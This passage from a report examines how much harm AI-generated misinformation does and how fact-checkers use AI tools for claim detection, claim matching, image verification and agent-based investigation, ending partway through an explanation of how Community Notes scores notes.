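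At a few hundred dollars each, one fake costs little but a thousand cost a lot. The best-known fake of the American campaign was a phone message in a cloned version of Joe Biden's voice that urged people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Its maker said the audio took 20 minutes and cost $1. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an impersonator could have recorded the message too. But someone who wanted a different message for every town would save a lot of money by using AI.

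Their count also doesn't measure audience, which the sceptical argument depends on. It includes only cases that journalists noticed, and the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had 133 entries in a list that began a few months earlier.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives a different explanation for why political creators rarely used AI to deceive. Many influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote a candidate, because hidden deception could bring legal trouble or damage their reputations. If they held back because they feared these consequences, anonymous accounts and foreign governments may not show the same restraint, since they have much less to lose.

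### How far newer AI fakes have spread

Kapoor and Narayanan's count is now two years old, and AI content has since grown to nearly a quarter of what Full Fact checks. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, written before the 2026 American elections, Linzer and Harper (2025) warned that the lack of catastrophe in 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability".

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) compares AI-generated posts with other misleading posts, using more than 91,000 that users had flagged through X's Community Notes. The AI-generated posts tended to come from smaller accounts but were more likely to go viral. This counts against the view of Simon and Altay, who saw no clear reason why AI content would outperform other content. But the AI-generated posts were also more often entertaining, and slightly less believable and harmful, so many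 viewers may have enjoyed them as jokes or spectacle without believing them.

The comparison covers only posts that users flagged. If users notice an AI video only once it is popular but flag an ordinary false claim sooner, the AI posts in the sample will be more viral than AI posts in general.

Election fakes can be convincing and well timed without changing the result. Three days before Ireland's presidential election in 2025, a deepfake falsely claimed that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, according to Newswav's *UK democracy under ‘immense strain’*. She won, although the fake may still have cost her votes.

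### 112 AI fakes seen in Britain

Full Fact and the University of Westminster tried to assess how much harm AI fakes could do. They collected 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that people in Britain had seen between 1 January 2025 and 31 March 2026. The set included videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements from chatbots.

The researchers used a model that Peter Cunliffe-Jones, the founder of the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, had developed from 250 examples of false information in Africa. CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*, from Westminster's media research institute, describes the three questions at its core:

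1. Would the claim, if believed, give people a substantively false understanding? A claim that is only narrowly inaccurate goes no further.
2. Do enough people believe it to cause the harm in question? One believer may be enough for an act of vigilante violence or for someone to take a dangerous remedy, while changing an election result may need thousands.
3. Do those believers have the means and the motivation to act on it, now or later if the claim is repeated?

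Fact-checkers from Africa Check, AFP and Full Fact helped turn the model into two tools and tried them on 100 false claims in 2024. A seven-question tool helps a team decide whether to check a claim, and a 14-question tool helps it assess the harm more fully once the check is complete. Independent researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison found that the tools helped fact-checkers concentrate on more consequential claims, but that different people and organisations could find it hard to apply the model consistently.

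The table gives the results for the 112 British examples.

| Assessment | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only narrowly inaccurate | 18 | 16.1% |
| Substantively false or misleading | 94 | 83.9% |
| Potential for at least one specific, substantive consequence | 46 | 41.1% |
| Little or no potential for such consequences | 66 | 58.9% |

The last two rows divide the same 112 items differently. Under the model, narrowly inaccurate claims cannot cause harm, so the 66 items with little or no potential for harm should include those 18 plus 48 that were seriously false but unlikely to lead to anything specific. About half of the substantively false items therefore had potential for harm.

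The possible harms fell into eight fields. Some were direct and personal, such as financial loss through scams, damage to health, or abuse serious enough to affect someone's health or behaviour. Another was social unrest and vigilante violence. The rest concerned people's dealings with the police and courts, attitudes to climate policy, susceptibility to conspiracy theories, and broader political and social attitudes. Of the possible outcomes Full Fact counted, 39 could affect much or all of society, ten could affect a particular community, eight could affect individuals from no particular group, and one could affect a specific person. The total exceeds the 46 items, presumably because one item could have several outcomes.

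A sceptic could point out that even among the AI fakes researchers chose to study, most had little potential to do specific harm, so counting fakes exaggerates the danger. The audience was also modest for a country of 69 million people. Full Fact puts the total at tens of millions of views, and even 90 million over 15 months would be only about 1.3 views per person.

Someone who worries about volume can reply that 46 potentially harmful items is a lot for such a small sample, and that people had to examine all 112 to find them. View counts alone would not have sorted the items, because under the model some harms need only one believer. A false cancer cure seen by 500 people could therefore matter more than a harmless joke seen by five million.

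The scoring accounts for part of the disagreement. The model counts a claim's contribution to attitudes that repeated exposure may change, whereas Simon and Altay doubt that repetition has much effect outside the laboratory. Someone who shares their doubts would probably count fewer than 46.

Full Fact describes the dataset as a snapshot, so the 41.1% does not apply to AI fakes in general. The true share is lower if the researchers favoured worrying examples, and could be higher if they favoured popular and amusing ones. The study had no comparison group of non-AI falsehoods, so its results can't show whether AI makes a claim more dangerous. Potential for harm also doesn't mean that harm occurred. Full Fact also wrote that more people in Britain were being exposed to more AI misinformation than ever before, but supporting that claim would require measurements from earlier years, taken in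 the same way.

### What exposure figures can miss

Researchers disagree about how serious the threat is. Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’* notes that the issue of Nature containing the review by Budak and colleagues also included a commentary arguing that online misinformation was a bigger threat to democracy than people think.

A common objection is that small exposures add up. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, an effect known as illusory truth. Someone who sees two false posts a month might remember neither and still come to find the claim familiar. Simon and Altay answer that the effect disappears when people distrust the source, and that repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Democrats believe them less. They also cite an experiment in which about 1.7 million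 American voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact. That is good evidence against large effects on voting, but weak evidence about whether repetition can make someone believe a false claim about a medicine.

AI might also make falsehoods easier to distribute. Kapoor and Narayanan treat distribution as a separate problem that AI leaves unchanged, but a platform's ranking system and its users both respond to signs of popularity, which AI-run accounts can fake. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on LLMs that write comments, imitate different personalities and coordinate over many rounds of interaction. Such accounts can make a false story look credible or popular. A reader who would ignore one stranger may take 50 apparent neighbours more seriously. Much of this research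 uses simulations or tests attacks on detection software, so it is better evidence of what is possible than of what has happened. There is also reason for caution about the effects, because researchers found no link between exposure to Russian trolls' tweets in 2016 and changes in voters' attitudes or behaviour. But people had to maintain each of those trolls' personas themselves.

Demand for false content is also less steady than the sceptical argument implies. After a shock such as the outbreak of the Iran war, many people want information that doesn't exist yet. The same happened in July 2024, after three girls were murdered in the English town of Southport. False claims about the attacker spread before the police had named him, and riots followed. One report concluded that AI-generated news sites funded by advertising had "played a role in injecting divisive falsehoods" into the discussion,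 according to Hello Rayo's *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit*. Simon and Altay's exception for subjects with little available information covers such cases, where a false story may do the most damage.

National averages can hide local effects too. A fake about a council candidate might reach only 3,000 people, but they could be a large part of the electorate. According to Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, researchers at New York University built an archive of political AI content partly to cover lower-level races, where some expected AI to have more impact than in national ones. Private messages are even harder to study because outsiders can't see what people forward in an encrypted group. Most exposure data also come from rich democracies, and Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that generative AI could do more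 harm elsewhere.

### Real evidence dismissed as fake

AI fakes can affect people who never see one. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. During the 2024 American campaign, a viral claim held that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fake because the side of her plane did not reflect the crowd. The Atlantic Council (2024) explained that the plane was angled away from the people and that journalists at the scene had taken their own pictures.

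Honest confusion can also lead people to doubt real events. In May 2026 some social media users doubted a picture of John Swinney, the leader of the Scottish National Party, because an edit meant to make a billboard clearer had left distortions. The event was real, according to Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts*. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reported a YouGov poll from that March in which only 3% of people in Britain said they found it very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine or AI-generated.

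Simon and Altay accept that the liar's dividend is real but doubt that AI adds much to it. Politicians denied inconvenient evidence long before generative AI, and whether this works depends mainly on how far people already trust the person making the denial. For example, the posts that dismissed genuine footage of the school in Minab needed no AI, since they only claimed that it came from another country. Simon and Altay also describe a small German experiment in which people who had watched a deepfake rated all types of media as less credible, even after learning that the video was fake. The participants saw one short video and the researchers did not follow them up, so nobody knows whether the distrust lasted.

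## The view that machines should assist professional fact-checkers

Fact-checkers have to find the few claims that matter among a great many posts. Full Fact, many researchers in automated fact-checking and most fact-checkers in recent surveys want software to do this searching and the other repetitive parts of the job. People would still choose what to investigate, weigh the evidence and decide the verdict. In *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society*, Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez (2026) attribute fact-checkers' turn to AI partly to better tools and partly to funding cuts since early 2025.

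Much of a fact-checker's work takes more patience than judgement, such as listening to a three-hour debate for one doubtful statistic or noticing that a minister has repeated a claim from last spring. Software can do both without getting tired. Interpreting an ambiguous claim, such as "vaccines can't stop the coronavirus spreading", is harder, and an organisation has to answer for a wrong decision.

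### From broadcasts and posts to a list of claims

Since 2016, Full Fact has built software to help fact-checkers, and more than 40 organisations in 30 countries were using it by early 2025. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) describes how the software collects newspaper articles, broadcasts, online videos, social media posts and the official record of Parliament. Speech recognition turns the audio into text, in real time for events such as election debates. The software then splits everything into sentences, about a third of a million on a typical weekday.

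Claim detection removes the sentences that nobody could usefully check. Full Fact uses a version of BERT, a Google language model that represents each word as numbers that depend on the surrounding words. People labelled tens of thousands of examples, according to a newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), and engineers adjusted the model until it could label new sentences the same way. The labels separate, for instance, claims about quantities from claims about causes and predictions. Full Fact reports that discarding predictions and other unsuitable sentences cuts the daily total from hundreds of thousands to tens of thousands.

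Other models identify the speaker and assign each article to one or more of 17 topics. Each claim also gets a score for how likely it is to be worth checking, and every morning the staff see the highest-scoring claims grouped by topic. One list included a misreported study of prostate cancer screening. A fact-checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and got a newspaper to correct its story.

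Generative models have since taken over some of this work because they can handle long transcripts. Full Fact uses them to find passages in a video that give health advice, make specific claims or use emotive language. In one two-hour podcast, the tool found the section containing serious vaccine misinformation, so the fact-checkers could watch that part first.

A mistake in the transcript carries through to every later step. A Nigerian journalist interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) said that most AI tools could not understand African accents. An Argentine fact-checker had better results with a transcription tool made in Argentina. Those interviews took place in summer 2024, before the current models, but language remains a problem. In February 2026, 36.5% of organisations told the International Fact-Checking Network that poor support for languages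 other than English was a barrier to using AI.

Software can also look for suspicious style. Researchers in AI4Trust, a European project, had an LLM check for 42 common features of disinformation, such as references to a secret group of conspirators. It agreed with human fact-checkers 70% of the time, according to Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news*. The project's text specialist thought this was good enough to flag claims for journalists, but agreement rates can be a poor guide to how useful a list of flagged posts will be.

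### Why most flagged posts can be false alarms

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 posts are worth checking. A detector with 90% recall flags 900 of those 1,000. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,000 posts.

| | Worth checking | Not worth checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged posts are worth checking, so the detector's precision is about 15%. In general, if *b* is the share of posts worth checking (the base rate), *r* is recall and *f* is the false alarm rate,

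precision = *b* × *r* ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

Precision is low because the false alarm rate applies to the posts that don't deserve a check, which outnumber those that do by 99 to 1. If only 0.1% of posts deserved a check, the same detector's precision would be under 2%.

At 30 seconds per flagged post, one person would need almost 49 hours to get through a day's list, including 41 hours on false alarms. An organisation with five employees can't do that. The detector still helps a good deal, because the team now looks at six or seven posts to find one worth checking, instead of 100. But the 900 posts worth checking are far more than the team could investigate.

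A small team can therefore use a much stricter detector. Suppose a higher threshold halves recall to 45% and cuts the false alarm rate to 0.5%. The list shrinks to 450 posts worth checking and 495 false alarms, a precision of about 48%. The detector now misses 550 posts that deserved a check, but this matters little to a team that publishes two checks a day, unless the missed posts include the most harmful ones.

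Ranking is meant to keep the posts most worth checking at the top. A simple ranking would multiply the number of people likely to see a claim by the probability that it is false and by the harm it would do if people believed it. A team reading from the top then needs precision in the first 50 items and can ignore the rest. All three quantities are hard to estimate. Reach changes by the hour, and judging harm may require local knowledge. In Full Fact's system, generative models now make a first estimate of potential harm, and fact-checkers decide what to pursue.

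A ranking can also reflect the habits of the people whose choices shaped it. The Nigerian journalist in Warren and colleagues' study noticed that Full Fact's live debate tool often picked out sentences containing figures or words such as "highest" and "lowest". If he was right, a dangerous claim without them could have received a low score. Most interviewees did not mind such errors much, because they had other ways to find claims.

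### Matching a new post to an old check

Claim matching looks for new statements of claims that someone has already checked. A search for shared words would miss many of them, because people express the same idea in different ways. Developers therefore use a model that turns each sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and train it so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

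cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|).

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96. The similarity of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is (12 − 12) ÷ 25 = 0, so the sentences count as unrelated. A developer sets a threshold, perhaps 0.8, and the system passes on every pair above it.

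Vectors make the first search cheap. Checking 300,000 new sentences a day against 10,000 old checks means comparing three billion pairs. A computer can multiply that many pairs of vectors quickly, whereas an LLM that read each pair for a hundredth of a cent would cost $300,000 a day. The system can save the slower, more careful comparison for the few pairs that pass the similarity threshold.

Full Fact needed that second step because similar sentences can make different claims. "Crime rose 10% in Leeds" and "Crime rose 10% in Leicester" differ by one word, but a fact-check of one doesn't settle the other. When its engineers relied on vectors alone, the system often confused different people or places. They added one program that checks whether both sentences name the same people, organisations and numbers, and another that labels the parts of speech. They also trained a small neural network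 to estimate the probability of a match from all this information. A newer version uses a generative model, which needs far fewer examples and so is easier to adapt to other languages.

Matching has an even worse base-rate problem than detection. Full Fact's *Bad information ruins lives* (2021), a set of slides, described the task as checking 100,000 sentences a day to find between zero and ten true matches. On a day with ten, a system with 90% recall would find nine. A 5% false alarm rate would add about 5,000 wrong alerts, and even a 0.1% rate would add about 100. For half the alerts to be right, the system could make only one false alarm for every 11,000 or so sentences that didn't match.

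At Full Fact, a person looks at the alert before acting on it. When several members of Parliament repeated the same misleading claim about migrant numbers, the tool found the repeats and staff asked the MPs to correct them. A person can also notice that the truth of a claim has changed. "Unemployment is at a record low" may be false when a fact-checker first examines it and true a year later, although its vector is the same both times.

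### One check on many posts

Meta uses matching on a much larger scale and lets software apply the label. Its reports to the EU give the number of posts that carried a fact-checking label and the number of fact-checking articles those labels were based on. *Report March 2025* (2025) covers the second half of 2024, and *Report March 2026* (2026) covers the second half of 2025.

| Platform and period (EU) | Posts labelled | Articles used | Posts per article |
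|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, July–December 2024 | over 27 million | over 150,000 | about 180 |
| Facebook, July–December 2025 | over 17 million | over 120,000 | about 140 |
| Instagram, July–December 2024 | over 1 million | over 43,000 | about 23 |

Most of these articles must be old or come from partners outside the EU. Meta had 29 partner organisations in the EU in late 2024. If each published 1.5 checks a day, the average in EDMO's count, they would produce about 8,000 articles in six months. Meta can evidently keep using an article to label copies for years, so the average of 140 copies per article covers only half a year, and the lifetime figure is probably higher.

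One more fact-check would not necessarily add 140 labels. A few widely copied hoaxes may account for most labels, and a check of an obscure claim may add a label only to the original post. The totals also depend on what people share and how strictly Meta matches posts to fact-checks. EDMO's *Top ten disinformation stories in the EU* reports that labels appeared on over 68 million items that people in the EU viewed on Facebook and Instagram in the second half of 2023. That is more than twice the figure for a year later.

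Meta copies a fact-checker's label only to posts that closely match the original, a stricter test than similarity of meaning. The fact-checker tells Meta whether the falsehood lies in the caption, the picture, the sound or a combination. If it is in the video alone, the label goes to every post with the same or a nearly identical video. If it depends on the video and caption together, both must match. Meta allows small differences in formatting or overlaid text but won't automatically label a post that makes the same claim in a new way, because a small change of wording can make a false claim true.

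This caution lets some obvious copies through. In March 2025, after police sent the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte to the International Criminal Court, a Facebook user posted footage of a Serbian protest with added chants of "Duterte!" and a caption placing it in the Netherlands. Fact-checkers had already rated similar videos false, but this one had different audio or captions, and Meta's system did not match it to them. Meta added the post to its fact-checking partners' queue, but they had too many other posts to review, and it received about 100,000 views. The Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* concluded that the video was near-identical to the checked ones and should have carried the label.

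The board also asked for a separate queue of posts that are similar, but not nearly identical, to content that has already been fact-checked. A person could then confirm each match, as happens at Full Fact. Meta classified the recommendation as work it already does.

Looser matching would catch more copies but put more labels on accurate posts. Suppose someone shares a real photograph of a flood with the wrong year in the caption. If the fact-checker marks the photograph alone as the problem, the software could also label a news report that used it correctly, a post that reproduced it to explain the hoax, or a joke that nobody would take literally. Fact-checkers can reduce this risk by telling the system to match whole posts. Even a 1% error rate on Meta's 17 million labels would affect 170,000 posts.

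Appeals give a rough idea of how often labels are wrong. Between October and December 2024, Facebook users in the EU complained 76,161 times about posts that Meta had shown to fewer people because of a fact-check, and Meta reversed 2,477 of those decisions, or 3.25%. On Instagram it reversed 243 of 2,279, or 10.66%. The figures come from EFCSN's *Public comment by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network on third-party fact-checking* (2025), which points out that Facebook reversed 53.73% of its decisions on hate speech after complaints. The network represents organisations that Meta pays and was arguing for the programme to continue.

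These percentages don't measure how often the matching was wrong. Many people whose posts were wrongly labelled probably never complained, and some who complained had shared something false. A reversal may also mean the original verdict was wrong, even though the software matched the post to it correctly. To measure matching errors directly, someone would have to draw a random sample of labelled posts and compare each with its fact-check.

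Fact-checks now spread less easily outside Meta's platforms than they once did. Programs can still use ClaimReview tags to find old verdicts, but Google Search no longer shows the fact-check summaries it built from those tags. EFCSN's *The Great Retreat* (2026) lists this change among the platforms' withdrawals from fact-checking.

### Finding evidence and drafting

When a claim is new, the next step is retrieval, in which a system turns the claim into search queries, collects pages and selects the passages that seem most relevant. An LLM can then summarise the evidence in each passage for or against the claim. Full Fact's *How does Automated Fact Checking work?* mentions data sources, recent reports and related claims among the material such a tool could find.

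Ordinary search ranks pages mainly by relevance, which is a weak guide to the quality of evidence. Ten websites that copied one press release may look like ten sources. The fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted original court documents or datasets, while research systems have tended to rely on Wikipedia, news stories and existing fact-checks. In an earlier review of papers that aimed to automate fact-checking, only 31% included a method for finding evidence.

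Six of Warren and colleagues' ten interviewees described bad experiences using chatbots to find evidence. For example, ChatGPT gave a Ukrainian journalist wrong answers about public figures. A Polish fact-checker found it more useful for answering questions about a long document he had uploaded, where he could check the answers against the text. These complaints are more than two years old, and many assistants have since gained web search. But a useful tool still has to detect when evidence is missing and hand the claim to a person. Nigerian developers built this into the Dubawa chatbot, which people can question on WhatsApp. If it finds no relevant reporting, it replies that the evidence is insufficient, and journalists can investigate the claim.

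Fact-checking organisations differ over whether AI should help with writing. Full Fact's journalists write their own articles. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 30.7% of organisations used AI for writing or editing and 55.5% for translation. A fluent draft may contain a detail that the evidence doesn't support. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports interviews with fact-checkers who had already encountered fabricated sources and citations in their own work with AI. An editor has to check each factual sentence against its source, which can use up much of the time the draft saved.

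### Checking images and video

Reverse image search is often the quickest way to expose an old picture with a new caption. The search engine converts the picture into a compact numerical description and looks for similar descriptions in its index. If a photograph supposedly taken yesterday appeared on a news site in 2019, the caption is false. A fact-checker can check a video by searching for individual frames.

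Reverse image search fails when the engine has never indexed the original, perhaps because the image circulated only in private messages. Cropping, mirroring or heavy editing can also prevent the engine from matching an image to its original. The earliest copy it finds may not be the first, and a newly generated picture may have no earlier copy.

A watermark can help fact-checkers identify AI-generated pictures. SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, makes slight changes to an image's pixels as the generator produces it. People can't see the resulting pattern, but a matching detector can find it. Its presence is strong evidence that a participating company's AI made or edited the image, but its absence is only weak evidence against AI use, because someone could have used a generator without SynthID or damaged the pattern by editing. A watermark also doesn't show that a picture is misleading,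 since a person may have used AI only to sharpen a genuine photograph.

Provenance metadata records where a file came from. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program attaches a record of how it created or changed the file and adds a cryptographic signature. If someone alters the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. However, taking a screenshot removes the record, and so do many uploads. A valid signature also can't show that an event wasn't staged, since a camera signs any photograph it takes.

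Platforms often fail to tell users what these tools could reveal. When the Oversight Board decided the Duterte case, Meta's ordinary "AI Info" label covered images with standard AI markers or whose uploaders had disclosed using AI, but not video or sound. An AI-generated video of supposed war damage in Haifa received over 700,000 views in 2025, and Meta declined to add its stronger "high risk" label after users reported it, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content*.

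The problem extends beyond Meta. In October 2025, the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback had professionals examine samples of 500 widely viewed posts for each of six platforms in each of four EU countries. *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* (Science Feedback, 2026) described AI-generated misinformation as "largely unlabelled". Full Fact wants the law to require consistent labels that work across platforms and AI systems.

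If a file has no watermark or metadata, fact-checkers can try a detector, a program trained on real and generated examples. It looks for statistical traces of a generator and returns a score, such as a 99.9% likelihood that an image is AI-generated. It may miss fakes from a generator that was absent from its training data, and compression can remove the traces or create misleading ones. The score can also mislead people about how certain the result is. If 100 of 1,000 suspicious videos are AI-generated, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate will flag 90 of them along with 45 real videos, so a third of the videos it flags will be real.

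Five of Warren and colleagues' interviewees dealt with this by trying several tools or looking for better copies of the file. Agreement between detectors is reassuring only if they make different mistakes, and two programs trained on similar examples may make the same ones. Detectors also check only whether footage is AI-generated, while fact-checkers need to know whether it shows what people claim. The footage in the Duterte video was real, so searching for the Serbian protest would have been more useful than testing for AI-generated images.

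### What fact-checkers want from the tools

Software researchers built many fact-checking systems that fact-checkers did not use. Liu, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centered NLP Fact-checking*, attributed this to a poor fit with fact-checkers' practices, values and needs. Research systems usually tried to predict a verdict, the step fact-checkers least wanted to automate.

Warren and colleagues asked ten fact-checkers from five continents what would make them trust a system. Nine talked about being able to replicate its work. They wanted to know which databases and pages the tool had searched, what terms it had used and why it had chosen one source over another. One American journalist imagined a tool showing that it had searched a person's tweets from the past 12 months and then filtered them by keyword. She had no use for the 20-page paper on deep learning that the maker of one real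 tool had supplied.

Some fact-checkers avoided paid tools even when they could afford them, because readers could not repeat the check. This limits which tools a newsroom can use, but it follows from how fact-checkers earn trust. If an article's main evidence is a score from a private detector, readers have to trust both the organisation and a program that neither they nor the organisation can inspect.

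Fact-checkers were particularly suspicious of numerical confidence scores. The director of a Polish organisation asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another Polish fact-checker said a bare score of 70% would make him more sceptical, but a reason for the doubt would help, such as learning that a key report's author had often had papers retracted.

An LLM can easily write reasons for its answer, but they may not describe how it reached that answer. The software's automatic log of queries and pages is better evidence of the search steps than the model's own account. The log can't show why the model gave one page more weight than another, so a fact-checker still has to open the sources.

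### How widely fact-checkers use AI

Most fact-checking organisations now use AI in some part of their work. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 53.3% had integrated AI tools, and another 27.7% had tested but not adopted them. Only 5.1% did not use AI at all, down from 20% a year earlier. Research and information gathering was the most common use, at 77.4%. These figures count organisations, so a newsroom where one person uses AI to transcribe interviews counts the same as one that uses AI at every step.

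Fact-checkers are using AI more but have not become more willing to put it in charge. The share expecting it to play a supporting role over the next three years rose from 66.9% to 73%, while the share expecting it to lead fell from 12.9% to 5.8%. The responding organisations differed somewhat between the two years, but interviews also suggest that fact-checkers prefer AI in a supporting role. The 29 fact-checkers whom Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed used AI to transcribe, summarise, gather evidence and find earlier checks, and many said it should not publish without human oversight. Fact-checkers have an interest in keeping their jobs, so their preferences are weak evidence about what AI can do, though better evidence about how organisations will use it in the near future.

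Half of the surveyed organisations had formal guidelines for AI by February 2026, up from 32% a year earlier. Of the 130 that answered a question about disclosure, 40% said they told readers when AI had played a significant part in a check, and 4.6% said they did not. Most of the others said the question did not apply to them. Ethical or editorial concerns were the most common barrier to using AI, at 54%, followed by cost at 48.9%.

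### How much time the tools save

Reports of time savings are common, but measurements are hard to find. Full Fact says that its podcast tool saved fact-checkers "a lot of time". It also says that 25 organisations in the Arab world found monitoring faster and simpler with its software, and that they published more than 200 articles about claims they had found with it. In its 2021 slides, Full Fact credited claim detection with a thousandfold increase in the number of claims found, but this doesn't help a team that already has too many. None of these reports compares the hours spent on a fact-check with and without the software.

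The possible saving depends on how much of the work a tool covers. If it handles a share *p* of the total time and does that part *s* times as fast, output rises by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*).

If monitoring and transcription take a fifth of a team's time and software makes them ten times as fast, the team can publish about 1.22 times as many checks (1 ÷ 0.82). Even if both were instant, that figure would rise only to 1.25. If investigation takes 60% of the time, making it ten times as fast would raise output to 2.17 times the original. Matching posts to existing checks avoids this limit because it lets the team apply each finished check to more posts. For new claims, though, large time savings require AI to do some of the investigation.

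### Caulfield's test on 82 photographs

Mike Caulfield, a researcher who teaches people how to verify online information, tuned an investigative AI agent on a couple of hundred examples and then tested it on 82 new photographs from X (Caulfield, 2026, *Manual fact-checking is over*). Some of the photographs were real and others fake, and only some had accurate captions. The agent ran overnight without supervision and had nearly finished by morning. Many of its results relied on earlier fact-checks, which Caulfield considers normal because much of the work consists of finding that someone has already covered the subject.

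In other cases the agent found new evidence. One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found the publisher's announcement that this version would not reach North American shops until June 2005. The picture carried a SynthID watermark, but the agent couldn't read it.

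The agent found the original of a picture showing the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red floral dress. It was taken on a film set in Melbourne, and in it Cena wore a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. The paper in his hand, a truck's taillight and a white car were the same in both versions, so readers could confirm the alteration by comparing them.

In a third example, Caulfield had to help by manually checking a picture of John F. Kennedy having a back brace fastened. The check took about 30 seconds and found a SynthID watermark, which could not show which part of the picture AI had made or changed. An auction house's photograph confirmed that Kennedy wore a brace, and a medical review described its role in his death as disputed. An "AI-generated" label alone would have left readers with a poor understanding of the claim.

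Caulfield predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will supervise a largely automated process that works in batches. He expects the profession to thrive and says people must still validate the agent's results. Under his forecast, people would still decide what to publish, but AI would do most of the investigating, a larger role than it has in the tools Full Fact described in early 2025. The International Fact-Checking Network's survey took place nine months before his test, so it can't show how fact-checkers would respond to an agent like this one.

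The examples are good evidence that an agent can do difficult visual research, but Caulfield gives no error rate. He chose which results to describe and does not say how he selected the 82 photographs. Even if every result was correct and the photographs were a random sample, the true error rate could be as high as about 3.6%, at a 95% confidence level. At that rate, an organisation publishing 1,000 unreviewed checks would make about 36 mistakes.

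Caulfield says the agent saves hours but did not time the work. The time saved depends largely on how long it takes to validate the results. Reviewing all 82 would take just under seven hours at five minutes each, or about 20 hours at 15 minutes each. The reviewer also has to catch a wrong date or a mistaken match in an otherwise convincing explanation, and may not look closely after approving 60 good results in a row.

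## The view that AI can write corrections and the public can judge them

Someone has to review the findings of an agent like Caulfield's before readers see them. Volunteers on X already do a similar job through Community Notes. The team that runs the program and several academics who work with it want AI to write large numbers of notes and people alone to decide which ones everyone sees.

Li, De and colleagues (2025) argue for this arrangement in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X, and the others were at American universities. The paper claims that readers trust a note because of who approved it, so it matters little who wrote it. Someone who distrusts both journalists and AI may still accept a correction that people with opposing views have rated helpful.

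AI could then answer obscure false claims that volunteers would not get round to. Volunteers would keep writing notes where people have the advantage, such as on breaking news, specialist subjects, and posts whose meaning depends on how a particular audience reads them. Raters' verdicts could also improve the AI through what Li and colleagues call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Developers would train one model to predict how different kinds of raters would judge a note, then adjust the note-writing model until its notes received good predicted ratings.

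### How the system scores a note

If X displayed every note that most raters liked, the larger political camp could win every dispute. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the method that the company, then still Twitter, built to prevent this. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and a later option, "somewhat helpful", counts as 0.5. The system tries to reproduce these numbers with a sum of four terms:

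predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + (*f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ).

The general mean, *μ*, reflects how readily raters as a whole call notes helpful. The rater's leniency is *i*ᵤ, and the note's helpfulness is *i*ₙ. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. The system isn't given raters' beliefs, so it infers their positions from the notes they have liked and disliked. If the rater and the note are on the same side of the scale, the product of *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ is positive and the system predicts approval. The helpfulness term captures only the approval that viewpoint, leniency and the general mean don't explain.

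To find all these values, a computer minimises

Σ(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (*μ*² + Σ*i*ᵤ² + Σ*i*ₙ²) + 0.03 × (Σ*f*ᵤ² + Σ*f*ₙ²).

The first part measures prediction errors, and the other two penalise large values. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so when either could explain a rating, the system mostly attributes it to viewpoint. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues described, a note needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 to be shown. The system labels a note "not helpful" if it scores −0.08 or below, and notes that score in between need more ratings.

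Suppose ten people rate each of two notes. Each rater has a known viewpoint of either −1 or +1 and zero leniency, and the general mean is 0.3. Each note gets eight "helpful" ratings and two "not helpful" ones.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at −1 | 8 helpful | 4 helpful, 1 not helpful |
| Raters at +1 | 2 not helpful | 4 helpful, 1 not helpful |
| Note's viewpoint (*f*ₙ) | −0.50 | 0 |
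| Note's helpfulness (*i*ₙ) | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Result | Needs more ratings | Displayed |

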